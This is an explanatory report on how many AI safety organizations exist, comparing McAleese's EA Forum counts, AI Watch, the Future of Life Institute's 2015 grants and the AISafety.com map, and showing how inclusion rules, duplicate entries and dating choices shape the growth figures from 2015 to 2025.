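# How many organizations work on AI safety: the counts, their rules and their growth from 2015 to 2025

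## What a count of AI safety organizations measures, and the first lists

AI safety is work that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, with human extinction as the extreme case. Companies, universities, charities, governments and people working alone all do some of it. Nobody keeps an official register, so counts of the field's organizations rely on lists compiled by volunteers, individual researchers or institutes, and the totals differ widely.

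Stephen McAleese, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion board, has published two counts. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) put the number of organizations doing technical research at about 20. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) listed 70 such organizations, plus 45 that work on policy, advocacy and similar activities. The map on AISafety.com, a directory site, had about 300 listings in 2026.

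The field almost certainly did not grow fifteenfold in four years, as those numbers suggest when read as a series. Some of the rise is real, but the three counts use different boundaries for the field, different rules for what to treat as one organization, and different ways of assigning dates. Those choices probably affect the totals more than anything that happened in the field between 2022 and 2026.

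### Where the field ends

In 2022, McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. This definition excludes bias in AI systems and the safety of self-driving cars.

Technical AI safety is research on AI systems themselves. Redwood Research, for example, studies how to keep control of AI systems that might not be trustworthy. Non-technical AI safety covers governance, policy, strategy and advocacy, and the Centre for the Governance of AI is a typical example. Field-building covers training, career support, funding, office space and other services that help people do safety work. Impact Academy, which helps experienced professionals move into safety jobs from other careers, does only field-building.

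McAleese has no separate heading for field-building, and includes some of it on the technical list and omits the rest. The AISafety.com map is more inclusive. According to its launch post, *Map of AI safety v2*, it covers the key organizations, programs and projects in the field, sorted into 16 categories. This difference in scope probably accounts for much of the gap between 70 and 300.

A broader definition can include many more organizations. In February 2024 the US standards agency NIST published the membership of a consortium attached to the government's new AI Safety Institute. NIST's *AISIC member list* (2024) includes Visa, Vanguard, Wells Fargo and Workday, along with many universities. These firms presumably want AI that works reliably, but hardly any of them would qualify under McAleese's definition.

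Organizations that do some safety work among other things are hard to count. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) is by a contractor who spent several weeks that spring trying to find every organization in the field on behalf of MATS, a research training program. One hard case was Non-Trivial, which gives young researchers mentoring and scholarships for work on biosecurity, climate, global health and AI risk. The contractor estimated that 10–25% of its effort goes to AI, but found it odd to count a fifth of a scholarship program. Another was the Human Line Project, which collects accounts of "AI psychosis", mental health crises linked to chatbot use. The contractor mainly associates "AI safety" with preventing extinction, and hadn't expected to find such a group.

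An estimate of people can roughly account for an organization that works only partly on AI safety by counting a fraction of its staff, but a count of organizations must either include Non-Trivial or leave it out. McAleese's 2025 post listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research center, with 25 staff. Someone who works there objected in the comments that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the risks in question. McAleese offered to lower the staff figure, but that would leave the number of non-technical organizations at 45.

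Another commenter, an academic in technical safety, pointed out that a lot of safety research happens in places that don't call themselves AI safety organizations, and suggested looking at Chinese institutes and American centers for "responsible AI". The commenter also asked what guidelines the list followed. McAleese, answering a similar question, said it included organizations that focus on, or contribute significantly to, the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can match people across most tasks), along with governance and advocacy work. Under that rule, the compiler still has to judge which contributions are significant.

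### What counts as one organization

Most lists include a rough measure of size, the full-time equivalent (FTE). One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two researchers who each work 20 hours a week count as one FTE. Each entry below comes from the technical list in McAleese (2025) and counts as one organization toward the total of 70.

| Kind of body | Entry | FTEs on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
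| Nonprofit | METR | 31 |
| Team inside a large company | Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Startup | Goodfire | 29 |
| Fellowship | SERI MATS | 20 |
| Shared workspace | Constellation | 18 |
| Professor's group | Jacob Steinhardt research group | 9 |
| Lone researcher | Stephen Byrnes | 1 |

A list can reasonably count a professor's group or a person working alone, and some of them matter more than institutes with their own building. But a compiler who counted only legal entities would remove several of these rows, and one who counted by parent institution would merge others. For example, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Steinhardt's group and the computer scientist Dawn Song each have a row, though all three are at the University of California, Berkeley.

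The same organization can also appear twice. OpenAI is on McAleese's technical list with 15 FTEs and on the non-technical list with 10, so adding 70 and 45 to get 115 organizations counts it twice. In 2022 McAleese also gave a row to the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work. A reader objected that many of its leading authors already worked at other organizations in the table.

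### Which year an entry belongs to

Measuring growth also requires dates. McAleese used founding years, counting for each past year the organizations that had started by then and had not closed. This gives a backdated count, such as a figure for 2015 calculated in 2025. The alternative is to keep old versions of a list and compare the number of entries in each.

Suppose a compiler first hears in 2025 of a group that began in 2019. A backdated count adds the group to the totals for 2019 and every later year, while a map with a running total of listings shows it as growth in 2025.

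Founding years are also uncertain. McAleese dated DeepMind to 2012 in the first post and to 2010 in the second. Both dates are for the company, and a safety team inside a company usually starts later. McAleese called the 2022 dates for professors' groups rough guesses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organizations in the field, opens in 2000 and closes in 2024 on the 2025 technical list, then opens in 2024 as an advocacy group on the non-technical list. The institute changed its line of work without closing, but the lists record a closure and a new founding.

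### AI Watch

AI Watch, a public database of people and organizations in AI safety, is one of the earliest attempts at a systematic list. Issa Rice started building it on October 23, 2017, with funding from Vipul Naik, who also contributed data. Rice writes that "there are no firm criteria for inclusion on this site" and then gives a best guess at how entries are chosen in practice.

Rice includes an organization if it has explicitly stated an interest in AI safety, risk or alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), preferably with some output to show for it. An organization also qualifies if someone with an explicit interest in safety argues that its work is relevant. The bar is deliberately low. It depends on what the organization says about itself or what others say about it, and very little on how much of its work is safety work.

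Rice handles two kinds of organization differently. Some study global catastrophic risks in general, with AI as one topic among several. Others are trying to build AGI and employ some safety staff. For both kinds, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety, but adds everyone when they can't be identified. A company that keeps its team structure private can therefore have more people in the database than one that names its safety team. This can distort a headcount, but it doesn't affect a count of organizations, because each company is one entry either way.

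Rice left out funders, hoping that Naik's separate donation-tracking site would cover them. This exclusion appears among the rules for people, so it isn't obvious whether a grantmaking organization could still have an entry. McAleese did include a large grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, on the 2025 non-technical list with 15 FTEs.

Rice's page gives no total for the organizations in AI Watch, and nobody seems to have published a dated one. The data is in the public domain, so anyone could in principle count them, but a raw count of the database would badly overstate the number of AI safety organizations. In June 2018 Rice extended the project to organizations outside AI safety under the name Org Watch, whose inclusion criteria Rice describes as "completely arbitrary", and the two sites share one database. It includes files on Cellular Agriculture Australia and the Global Volcano Risk Alliance.

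Unlike the later lists, the database uses the position as its basic unit. Each position links a named person to a named organization and has fields for start and end dates, which contributors fill in from archived team pages, LinkedIn and blog posts. If the dates were complete, readers could count the organizations with at least one person working on safety in any year, which would be much better evidence than a founding year. Rice concedes that many dates are missing because they are hard to find.

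The site's coverage is also weak. Rice wrote that it already had the main AI safety organizations and mostly lacked individual researchers, but a user who searched it some years later found no entry for Conjecture, the Alignment Research Center, Apart Research or the Centre for the Governance of AI. McAleese dates three of those four to 2021 or 2022, so Rice's remark could have been accurate at first and become outdated as new groups appeared faster than a part-time project could add them. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows a change to the project's files as recently as January 30, 2026, and 138 open issues.

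People have used AI Watch mainly to estimate headcounts. In 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours drew on it to estimate that about 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. The width of that interval gives some idea of how much judgment it takes to get a total from the database.

### The Future of Life Institute's maps and its 2015 grants

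The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, has a diagram of research topics called the *FLI AI Safety Research Landscape*. Its title sometimes leads people to mistake it for a directory of the field. The diagram draws together research agendas and papers to lay out "technical research threads" that could make AI more robust and beneficial. Hovering over a node shows a definition of the topic, clicking it opens a discussion, and orange links explain how one topic relates to another.

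The map can't be used to count organizations. Its number of nodes is the number of topics its makers chose to distinguish, and any one topic might have twenty groups working on it or none. The institute also offers the same content in an academic paper. The map's page has no date, so the map is not much use for tracking topics over time either. A companion diagram, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Value Alignment Research Landscape*, also charts research topics and extends the coverage to ethics and governance.

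The Future of Life Institute's first round of research grants is a better source of names, and the nearest thing to a snapshot of the field in 2015. After a conference in Puerto Rico that January, Elon Musk pledged $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and the institute called for proposals. On July 1 it announced that 37 research teams, out of nearly 300 applicants, would receive about $7 million between them, according to the release reproduced in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The institute's own figures differ slightly. The *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (Future of Life Institute, 2016) puts the applicants at over 300 principal investigators and research groups, and the program page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* (Future of Life Institute), lists $6.5 million for "37 researchers".

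The 37 grants are variously counted as teams, projects or researchers, but never as organizations. The call for proposals defined a project grant as money for a small group of collaborators at one or more institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists one grant for a research center, $1.5 million to Nick Bostrom at Oxford, and four for conferences and education, which leaves 32 for projects. Stanford and Oxford each appear at least twice. Stanford's grants include one for Michael Webb's study of AI's economic effects and one for a summer program under Jacob Steinhardt.

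Some recipients were tiny. AI Impacts, a project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this grant and a smaller one from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. McAleese's 2025 list includes AI Impacts as a full entry, with 2014 as its founding year.

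The round is both too broad and too narrow to measure the field. The call invited work on unemployment, privacy and the legal liability of autonomous systems, much of which McAleese's definition would exclude. It was also open only to academic and other nonprofit institutions, so DeepMind could not have appeared however much safety research it did. The 300 applications show that many researchers would take up the subject if someone paid for it, not that 300 groups were already working on it. Open Philanthropy, which contributed $1,186,000, did so mainly to help the field grow. On that view, some of the 37 teams joined the field because of the grant.

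The founding years in McAleese (2025) give a much smaller count for 2015. Only five technical entries date from that year or earlier: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, DeepMind, the Czech company GoodAI and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The gap is partly due to academics who won a grant but are not on the later list, such as Thomas Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society. It is also partly due to later dates for people who are on the list. Vincent Conitzer won a 2015 grant to build AI systems that make plausible moral judgments, but Conitzer's entry on the 2025 list begins in 2022.

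## McAleese's database: how it was built and the growth it shows

McAleese's two posts give growth rates for the number of organizations, which AI Watch and the Future of Life Institute's maps do not. McAleese published the tables behind those rates, so readers can check them. The tables support the claim of fast growth after 2020, but some of the stated totals are wrong, and the yearly growth rate depends heavily on the starting year chosen.

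### The 2022 count

In September 2022, McAleese mainly wanted to know how many people worked on AI safety. McAleese listed organizations that met the existential-risk definition, estimated how many full-time researchers each one had, and added up the results. "Meta-level work", such as the post itself, counted as non-technical.

For staff numbers, McAleese trusted organizations' own web pages most, then people who worked there, then counts of publication authors, and then LinkedIn. These sources help estimate the staff of an organization already on the list, but McAleese didn't explain how organizations got onto it.

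To measure growth, McAleese made a second table with the founding years of the technical organizations. The post gives their number as 20, which is a fair approximation, though none of its tables has exactly 20. The founding-year table has 18 rows, one of which is the Alignment Forum website, while the technical staff table names 21 organizations. Four of those 21 have no founding year: GoodAI and groups at MIT, at Carnegie Mellon and in Prague. McAleese added them to the staff table after readers commented, apparently without updating the founding-year table.

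McAleese then fitted an exponential curve, which rises by the same percentage every year, and got growth of about 14% a year. The period seems to start in 2000, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was the only entry, because growing from 1 to 18 entries over 22 years works out at 14% a year. Half of the 18 entries date from 2021 or 2022, so recent growth was faster than 14% a year.

McAleese extended the curve to forecast 40 technical organizations by 2029, or by 2030 in the post's conclusion. At 14% a year, the count would double in a little over five years, from 20 in 2022 to 40 by early 2028. The later forecast dates suggest that the fitted curve was at around 16 in 2022, below the actual count.

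The forecast was much too low. McAleese's 2025 table passes 40 organizations in 2023, but it already has 39 for 2022, so much of the error came from the forecast's starting count.

### How McAleese built the 2025 tables

McAleese began the 2025 post by searching for organizations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a research training program, also shared data. The post doesn't include the number of entries that came from each source.

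McAleese explained the search method only because a commenter asked about it and whether the staff numbers came from Gemini. McAleese replied that Gemini had helped find organizations, but that the staff estimates came from visiting their websites by hand. This is reassuring about the entries on the list, but it doesn't show how many organizations the search missed.

For each organization, McAleese recorded a founding year, a category and an estimate of FTEs. The technical table also has a column for the year of closure, which has three entries, all for 2024: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and Sam Bowman's research group at New York University. The non-technical table has no such column, so its count cannot fall from one year to the next.

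The FTE estimates draw on team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and McAleese describes the final figure as "an intuitive guess". Mistakes in these guesses don't affect the number of organizations.

Each organization gets one category. Of the technical entries, 16 are in a miscellaneous group, 15 work on the safety of large language models, and 10 work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Anthropic appears only under interpretability, though it also does other safety work. The category counts are therefore a poor guide to how many organizations work on a topic.

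McAleese also left the inclusion rule out of the post and gave it only in a reply to a reader who asked why some policy groups were missing. The rule requires an organization to focus on AGI safety or contribute significantly to it. In another reply, McAleese said the technical entries deal with misuse of AI as well as misalignment, where a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

The 2025 rule is probably looser than the 2022 one, which required work on existential risk and counted only full-time researchers. For example, five technical entries are now in an "AI security" category, including the venture-backed startup Virtue AI. Some such companies may care about catastrophic risks, while others may mostly want to protect customers' software. The 2025 rule allows both, so part of the difference between the two posts could come from the change in rules.

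The last steps were to count the organizations active in each year from 2010 to 2025 and fit a curve to the result.

### Errors in the stated totals

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* reports 70 technical organizations, 67 of them active in 2025, and 49 non-technical ones. Neither total matches the tables in the post.

The technical error was a duplicate entry. Apart Research, which runs research hackathons among other things, originally had two rows, one listing 10 FTEs and the other 40. When a commenter asked whether one row was for the core team and the other for volunteers, McAleese said it was a mistake and promised to remove the duplicate.

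The corrected table has 69 rows, including a single row for Apart Research with 30 FTEs. The FTEs add up to 629, the total in the post's text, so no organization seems to be missing. McAleese evidently corrected the staff total but forgot to lower the number of organizations. The line at the bottom of the table still has the old figures, 70 organizations and 645 FTEs. The correct counts are 69 technical organizations and, after the three closures, 66 active ones.

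The non-technical discrepancy is harder to explain. The text gives 49 organizations and 500 FTEs, but the table has 45 rows totaling 489 FTEs. McAleese had told commenters that more organizations would go on the list, including more of the leading AI companies. McAleese may have added four to the linked spreadsheet and the text but not to the table in the post. The count of 45 is safer to use because the table is the only place in the post that lists the organizations' names and founding years.

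### The series from 2015 to 2025

The following series counts the rows by founding year and excludes the closed organizations from 2024 on. Like McAleese's own curve, it is a backdated count.

| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Combined, without double counting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2015 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 2016 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 2017 | 11 | 10 | 19 |
| 2018 | 13 | 14 | 25 |
| 2019 | 13 | 17 | 28 |
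| 2020 | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| 2021 | 25 | 21 | 44 |
| 2022 | 39 | 25 | 60 |
| 2023 | 49 | 32 | 76 |
| 2024 | 61 | 43 | 99 |
| 2025 | 66 | 45 | 106 |

The combined column is lower than the sum of the other two because some organizations are in both tables. In 2025, five were in both: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute. In 2015, only DeepMind was. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from one table to the other in 2024, so it is never counted twice.

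Counting an organization in the year it closes raises the 2024 number of technical organizations from 61 to 64 and reduces the increase in 2025 from five to two.

In these tables, the field grew from about 10 organizations to about 106 in ten years. Kidd, who had shared data for the lists, gave a higher figure in a November 2025 comment under *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), mentioning "~150 AI safety-promoting orgs" in passing, without a list or a definition. The figure is rough, but Kidd follows the field closely, so it suggests that 106 is more likely to be too low than too high.

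### How the starting year changes the growth rate

The number of technical organizations grew from 5 in 2015 to 66 in 2025, an average of 29% a year. The 2025 count is 13.2 times the 2015 count, and the tenth root of 13.2 is about 1.29. The number of non-technical organizations grew 7.5-fold over the same period, from 6 to 45, which by the same calculation is an average of 22% a year.

These averages move a lot with the starting year.

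| Growth per year up to 2025, starting in | Technical | Non-technical | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 23% | 29% | 27% |
| 2015 | 29% | 22% | 27% |
| 2016 | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| 2020 | 33% | 19% | 26% |
| 2022 | 19% | 22% | 21% |

Starting in 2016 instead of 2015 lowers the technical growth rate from 29% to 23%, because the count doubles from 5 to 10 in 2016. OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Truthful AI and the groups of Jacob Steinhardt and David Krueger enter the table that year. The dates for Steinhardt's and Krueger's groups are among McAleese's rough guesses, and if both groups started in 2015, the ten-year rate falls to 25%. The rate is very sensitive to errors of this size because it starts from only five organizations.

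The starting year also makes it hard to compare McAleese's two posts. Technical growth is 14% a year in the first post, apparently measured from 2000, and 24% in the second, apparently measured from 2010. Measured from 2000, the 2025 table gives about 18% a year, so more than half of the apparent increase comes from leaving out the slow first decade.

An exponential curve fitted to the logarithms of the corrected technical series from 2010 to 2025 also rises by 24% a year. Removing the duplicate row barely changes this rate, because the curve is fitted to all sixteen years and the duplicate added only one organization in the last few.

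McAleese reports that a straight line fits the non-technical data well, and that the linear models "describe an approximately 30% annual growth rate". But a straight line can't have a constant percentage growth rate, because it adds the same number of organizations each year to a growing total. Adding four organizations a year is growth of 67% when there are six, and 10% when there are forty.

The 30% is probably an average compound rate for the whole period, reported next to the wrong kind of curve. DeepMind is the only non-technical entry that existed in 2010. Going from 1 organization to the stated 49 by 2025 requires growth of just under 30% a year, as does going from DeepMind's 10 FTEs to the stated 500. If the 30% was calculated this way, it depends on a starting count of one organization and on treating DeepMind as a governance organization from its founding.

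McAleese also gives a growth rate of 21% a year for technical FTEs, which comes from the same founding years and so isn't separate evidence that the field grew. McAleese gave every organization its current staff in every year since it started, so the FTE curve is the organization curve with larger organizations weighted more heavily. DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety FTEs in 2010. The resulting estimate for 2015 is about 50 FTEs. A commenter who was around then thought this was too high and guessed at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed.

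### Whether growth is slowing

A reader of the 2025 post doubted that an exponential curve was the right choice, because the last data point made the curves look more like an S, with fast growth that levels off. McAleese replied that the curves flattened because it was only September, so the data didn't yet include organizations that would start later in 2025.

The reply is correct, but three missing months can't explain the whole drop. The technical table has 15 organizations founded in 2024 and 5 in 2025. At the same pace, 2025 would have ended with 6 or 7, less than half the 2024 number. The non-technical table has 11 for 2024 and 2 for 2025. A better defense would be that groups only a few months old are hard to find, since many won't have much of a website or any published work. That would lower the 2025 count even in a list made on December 31.

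The earlier years are more informative because they don't depend on the incomplete year. There were 9 new technical organizations in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024, or about 12 a year with no strong trend. Percentage growth in the total number of technical organizations clearly slowed, from 56% in both 2021 and 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 24% in 2024.

New non-technical organizations, by contrast, numbered 2, 4, 7 and 11 in the same four years. McAleese chose a straight line for this list, while noting that growth seemed to accelerate around 2023. The best-fitting straight line starts below zero in 2010 and reaches only 37 in 2025, when the table has 45. For the years since 2020, swapping the two curves would arguably give a better fit, with the straight line for technical organizations and the exponential for non-technical ones.

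Four years of small numbers are too little data to tell whether growth is exponential or linear, and the difference matters mostly for forecasting. The 66 technical organizations would become about 190 by 2030 if they grew 24% a year, but 126 if 12 new ones opened each year and none closed.

McAleese doesn't seem to have tested either forecast with a newer count. As of June 2026, McAleese's later posts on the forum LessWrong were a jointly written review of technical safety research and a book review. The closest thing to a successor is the search a contractor did for MATS in spring 2026. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes how the contractor estimated each organization's headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor expected MATS to publish a formal report later in the year. The contractor calls the work a snapshot, so it would also need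 founding years to extend McAleese's series.

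## The AISafety.com map: what it lists and how many entries are organizations

The AISafety.com map had 312 listings on March 25, 2026, almost three times as many as in McAleese's 2025 tables. About 220 of the listings are separate organizations. The rest are mostly blogs, podcasts and reference sites, plus some documents, a few individual researchers, and programs whose parent organization is already listed.

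### From aisafety.world to version 2

The map began at aisafety.world in spring 2023. Its launch post, *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem* (2023), offered a "reasonably comprehensive list of organizations, people, and resources". The list included blogs, podcasts and YouTube channels as well as research groups, training programs and funders, so not every entry was an organization. The map was illustrated, with areas such as "Resource Rock", and readers could hover over an item for a short description or click through to its website.

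A volunteer who goes by plex got the project started, and Nonlinear, a nonprofit that supports AI safety work, funded it through a bounty. Anyone could suggest a correction by commenting on the spreadsheet that held the data. When a reader asked how the map would get resources in future, its maker didn't know of any plans.

In March 2024, *Interactive AI Governance Map* announced a separate map for governance at aigov.world. It too had money from Nonlinear and a spreadsheet for corrections. One commenter thought the map would soon need a section for grassroots advocacy groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to pause AI development.

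Version 2 of the main map came out in April 2025 at AISafety.com/map. It has 16 categories, including advocacy, and a searchable list below the map shows the same data. Its makers also added a "graveyard" for discontinued projects because, according to *Map of AI safety v2*, they saw value in being able to look these up. The graveyard is one of the map's best features, because when a directory deletes groups that close, readers can't tell them from groups the compilers never found.

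### Who maintains the map

Alignment Ecosystem Development, a small organization that builds online resources for the field, maintains AISafety.com. The site originally relied on volunteers and its owner, Søren Elverlin, who paid the costs himself. Its *About us* page lists a budget of about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. The money pays for one full-time and one part-time salary, and more than 30 volunteers help with particular projects. Elverlin leads the work and Bryce Robertson manages it.

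The people who maintain the map divide their attention between it and the rest of the site. *New homepage for AI safety resources* lists ten resource pages on the site, including separate ones for courses, funders, jobs, events and local communities.

Anyone can propose an entry with a "Suggest listing" button, and the team presumably makes the final decision. Four days after version 2 launched, a reader asked whether the makers had deliberately left out Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. They hadn't, and Robertson added it to the map, noting that it was already on the site's funders page.

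*Bryce Robertson's Shortform* explains that upkeep was "largely ad hoc" for a long time, with the team making changes only as it heard of them. The team has since set a schedule for thorough sweeps through the whole database behind each resource, and it still makes immediate corrections between sweeps.

### The inclusion rule

*AI Safety World*, an undated page, sets out the first map's rule for entries. An entry had to aim to reduce existential risk from AI and have produced at least one output toward that goal, such as a research paper, a media publication or an infrastructure project. It also had to be still active and expected to produce more. The compilers could make exceptions for new projects that focused explicitly on existential risk and had founders with a good track record. They thought exceptions were especially useful for training programs, where the first output is often large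 and early visibility helps.

This test is stricter than AI Watch's, which accepts a stated interest in safety and prefers some output but does not require it. However, a podcast can pass the stricter test as easily as a research institute can.

The compilers usually grouped individuals with their organization or research agenda but sometimes listed them separately, and they said they hadn't settled how notable a person needed to be. An organization that did almost nothing except run a training program or a media channel got one listing, but one with other notable activities could have two.

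The launch post for version 2 gives no rule, and the entries suggest that the team no longer applies the old one strictly, if at all. The map includes xAI and DeepSeek, AI developers that "basically don't have safety teams" according to *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*. It also includes Paul Christiano's blog, with a note that the blog is no longer active but has a high-quality archive, and Victoria Krakovna's blog, whose last post on AI was in 2023.

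The working rule is probably closer to including whatever someone trying to understand or join the field should know about. That would fit the site's stated purpose of helping people who are fairly new to AI safety find their way around. A newcomer needs to know that xAI exists, and might learn a lot from Christiano's old posts. But it's a poor rule for counting AI safety organizations, because the map can list bodies that do no safety work or are no longer active.

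### What the 312 listings are

Many listings have more than one category. Governance, for example, is the first category on 31 listings and appears on 45 in all. The table below counts each listing once, under its first category. It then narrows the total in three steps, based on what each listing appears to be from its name and description on the map.

| First-named category | All listings | After removing media and resources | After removing programs with a listed parent | After removing people and documents |
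|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Governance, strategy or advocacy | 66 | 66 | 65 | 63 |
| Conceptual or empirical research | 57 | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Blogs, newsletters, podcasts and video | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training and education | 40 | 40 | 31 | 31 |
| Funding | 33 | 33 | 27 | 26 |
| Research support | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Other resources | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Career support | 12 | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Capabilities research | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
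| Forecasting | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **312** | **250** | **232** | **221** |

"Capabilities research" means work that makes AI systems more powerful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are in this row, though each has empirical research as a second category. "Research support" covers shared offices, incubators, operations help and similar services.

The first step removes the 62 listings for media and resources, including a chatbot that answers objections about existential risk, a set of flashcards for memorizing the map, and the *Dwarkesh Podcast*. It also removes a few organizations. For instance, the map describes AI Safety Support as a field-building organization but lists it under resources because it now mainly hosts a long list of links.

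The second step removes 18 programs, websites and services whose parent organization has its own listing. For example, it removes the GovAI Fellowship because the Centre for the Governance of AI is listed separately, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's internship for the same reason. It also removes the Center on Long-Term Risk's fund and fellowship, leaving one of its three listings. Five more of the 18 are pages or sites that Alignment Ecosystem Development maintains, such as AISafety.com's directory of advisors.

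The most debatable removal is AI Impacts. The map lists it as run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has its own listing, but McAleese gives AI Impacts a separate row. Counting it separately would raise the final total to 222.

**People and documents.** The third step removes four listings for individual researchers: John Wentworth, Roman Yampolskiy, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Steve Byrnes. It also removes seven for pieces of writing or ideas, including a 2022 forum post about careers in alignment and *Narrow Path*, a set of policy proposals by the campaign group ControlAI, which has its own listing.

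That leaves 221, which is still approximate. Three of the remaining training programs belong to Kairos, and two other listings belong to the Foresight Institute. Neither organization has its own listing, so counting each one once would lower the total to 218. There are probably more cases like this, because the descriptions don't always include a program's parent organization.

Some of the 221 are also only loosely organizations. The China AI Safety & Development Association represents Chinese institutions in international discussions about AI. It works as a network of existing institutions, and the contractor who searched the field for MATS found that it has no staff and almost no budget. The contractor described the website of another entry, Legal Safety Lab, as a statement of the problem, a call to action and contact details, but said the group may be doing some things quietly. Other entries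 are substantial but only partly about AI, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university research on many existential risks.

Small editorial changes also affect the count. Between March 7 and March 25, 2026, the number of listings under research support fell from 27 to 25 because the team moved two to other categories, though neither had closed. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, went to resources, and the Alignment Foundation went to funding under a slightly longer name. If Neuronpedia had kept its earlier category, the first step in the table would not have removed it.

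### Field-building

Of the 221 organizations, 91 work mainly in training, funding, research support or career support. This coverage of field-building is the map's biggest advantage over McAleese's tables. Organizations that run shared offices or handle other groups' accounts rarely publish research, so a compiler who looks for research output can easily miss them.

Without those four categories, the map lists 130 organizations, much closer to the 106 in McAleese's tables. Most of the gap between the two lists therefore seems to come from their difference in scope, though the lists may still name different organizations.

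Even the map's coverage of field-building is incomplete. AISafety.com has a separate map of more than 100 in-person communities, such as city and university groups. A few university groups, such as Georgia Tech's, are also on the main map, but most local groups apparently aren't. Adding them all could raise the number of listings by about a third, even if no new organizations had started.

### Why 167 and 312 don't give a growth rate

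The only early figure for the map's size comes from the flashcards Robertson built from the first map's data. According to the announcement, *Anki deck for learning the main AI safety orgs, projects, and programs*, they covered 167 organizations, projects and programs active at the time. LessWrong's *Collections and Resources* page dates the post to September 30, 2023.

The list grew from 167 to 312 in just under two and a half years, or about 29% a year. The number of technical organizations on McAleese's list also grew by 29% a year from 2015 to 2025, but the match is almost certainly a coincidence and not a sign that the two lists confirm each other.

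The two figures may not cover the same kinds of listing. The announcement doesn't mention blogs or podcasts, though the first map had both. If Robertson left them out of the cards, the comparison should use the 250 listings that remain after removing media and resources, which lowers the growth rate to 18% a year.

Some of the new listings also point to AISafety.com's own pages, with one for its homepage and five for its directories and guides. Another is for Robertson's flashcards, which couldn't have been in the data used to make them.

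The team also put much more work into the map over this period. In 2023 the map had a one-off bounty and volunteers, with no known plan for future funding. The site later had paid staff and scheduled sweeps, which would find more organizations even if the field had stayed the same size. Tarbell, for example, would look new in any comparison of the map before and after April 19, 2025.

Some of the increase comes from new organizations. Safe Superintelligence, the company that Ilya Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI, didn't exist in September 2023. To separate new organizations from the rest, someone would need to match the 167 flashcards against the 2026 list and find the founding year of every organization that appears only on the 2026 list.

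## How late discovery, unrecorded closures and missing groups distort the growth figures

Both of McAleese's posts name their technical organizations, and the second gives a founding year for each. Readers can therefore separate the groups that started after 2022 from those that McAleese found later. Nobody has yet done this check for the AISafety.com map.

### Late discovery

The corrected table in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists 66 active technical organizations and implies that 39 existed by the end of 2022, which would mean growth of 19% a year over three years. McAleese's 2022 post named only 21, so comparing the totals in the two posts would put growth at 46% a year.

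Nineteen of those 39 were on the 2022 list and 20 were not. Thirteen of the 20 date from 2021 or earlier, including EleutherAI, Constellation and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, so they already existed when the first post came out. McAleese knew about at least two of the 20 in 2022, because the first post listed Epoch AI in its non-technical table and counted MATS researchers in a row called "Other". A few more, such as the security company Lakera, may have been included because the 2025 rule was looser.

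McAleese added 49 rows between the posts. About two-fifths are for organizations that already existed, and 29 are for organizations that started after 2022.

A backdated count puts each organization in its founding year, but only after the compiler finds it. The table below shows how much the second post raised the number of technical organizations for earlier years. The first post gives no founding year for four organizations. The table uses the second post's dates for three of them and lists the fourth, the Prague group, under 2022.

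| Year | From the 2022 list | From the 2025 list | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2016 | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| 2018 | 8 | 13 | 63% |
| 2020 | 9 | 16 | 78% |
| 2021 | 13 | 25 | 92% |
| 2022 | 21 | 39 | 86% |

The increases are much bigger for the years just before the first post, which suggests that young groups are the hardest to find. If the 2025 list also misses young groups, its most recent counts and the growth it shows are too low.

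A reader of the 2025 post noticed something similar in the headcounts, where McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 technical researchers in the first post to over 100 in the second. The reader suggested that McAleese kept discovering people who had been in the field for years, and that if past revisions were a guide, the true current number would be 50–100% higher than the estimate.

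McAleese gave two possible reasons for the revisions. The second post included more organizations, and it used each organization's current staff number for every past year, whereas the first had assumed that staff numbers grew steadily from the founding date. The second reason explains nearly all of the revision for 2016. Applying the new assumption to the staff numbers in the 2022 post gives 110 researchers in 2016 without adding any organizations. The reader's inference is therefore weak for headcounts, at least if it rests on 2016.

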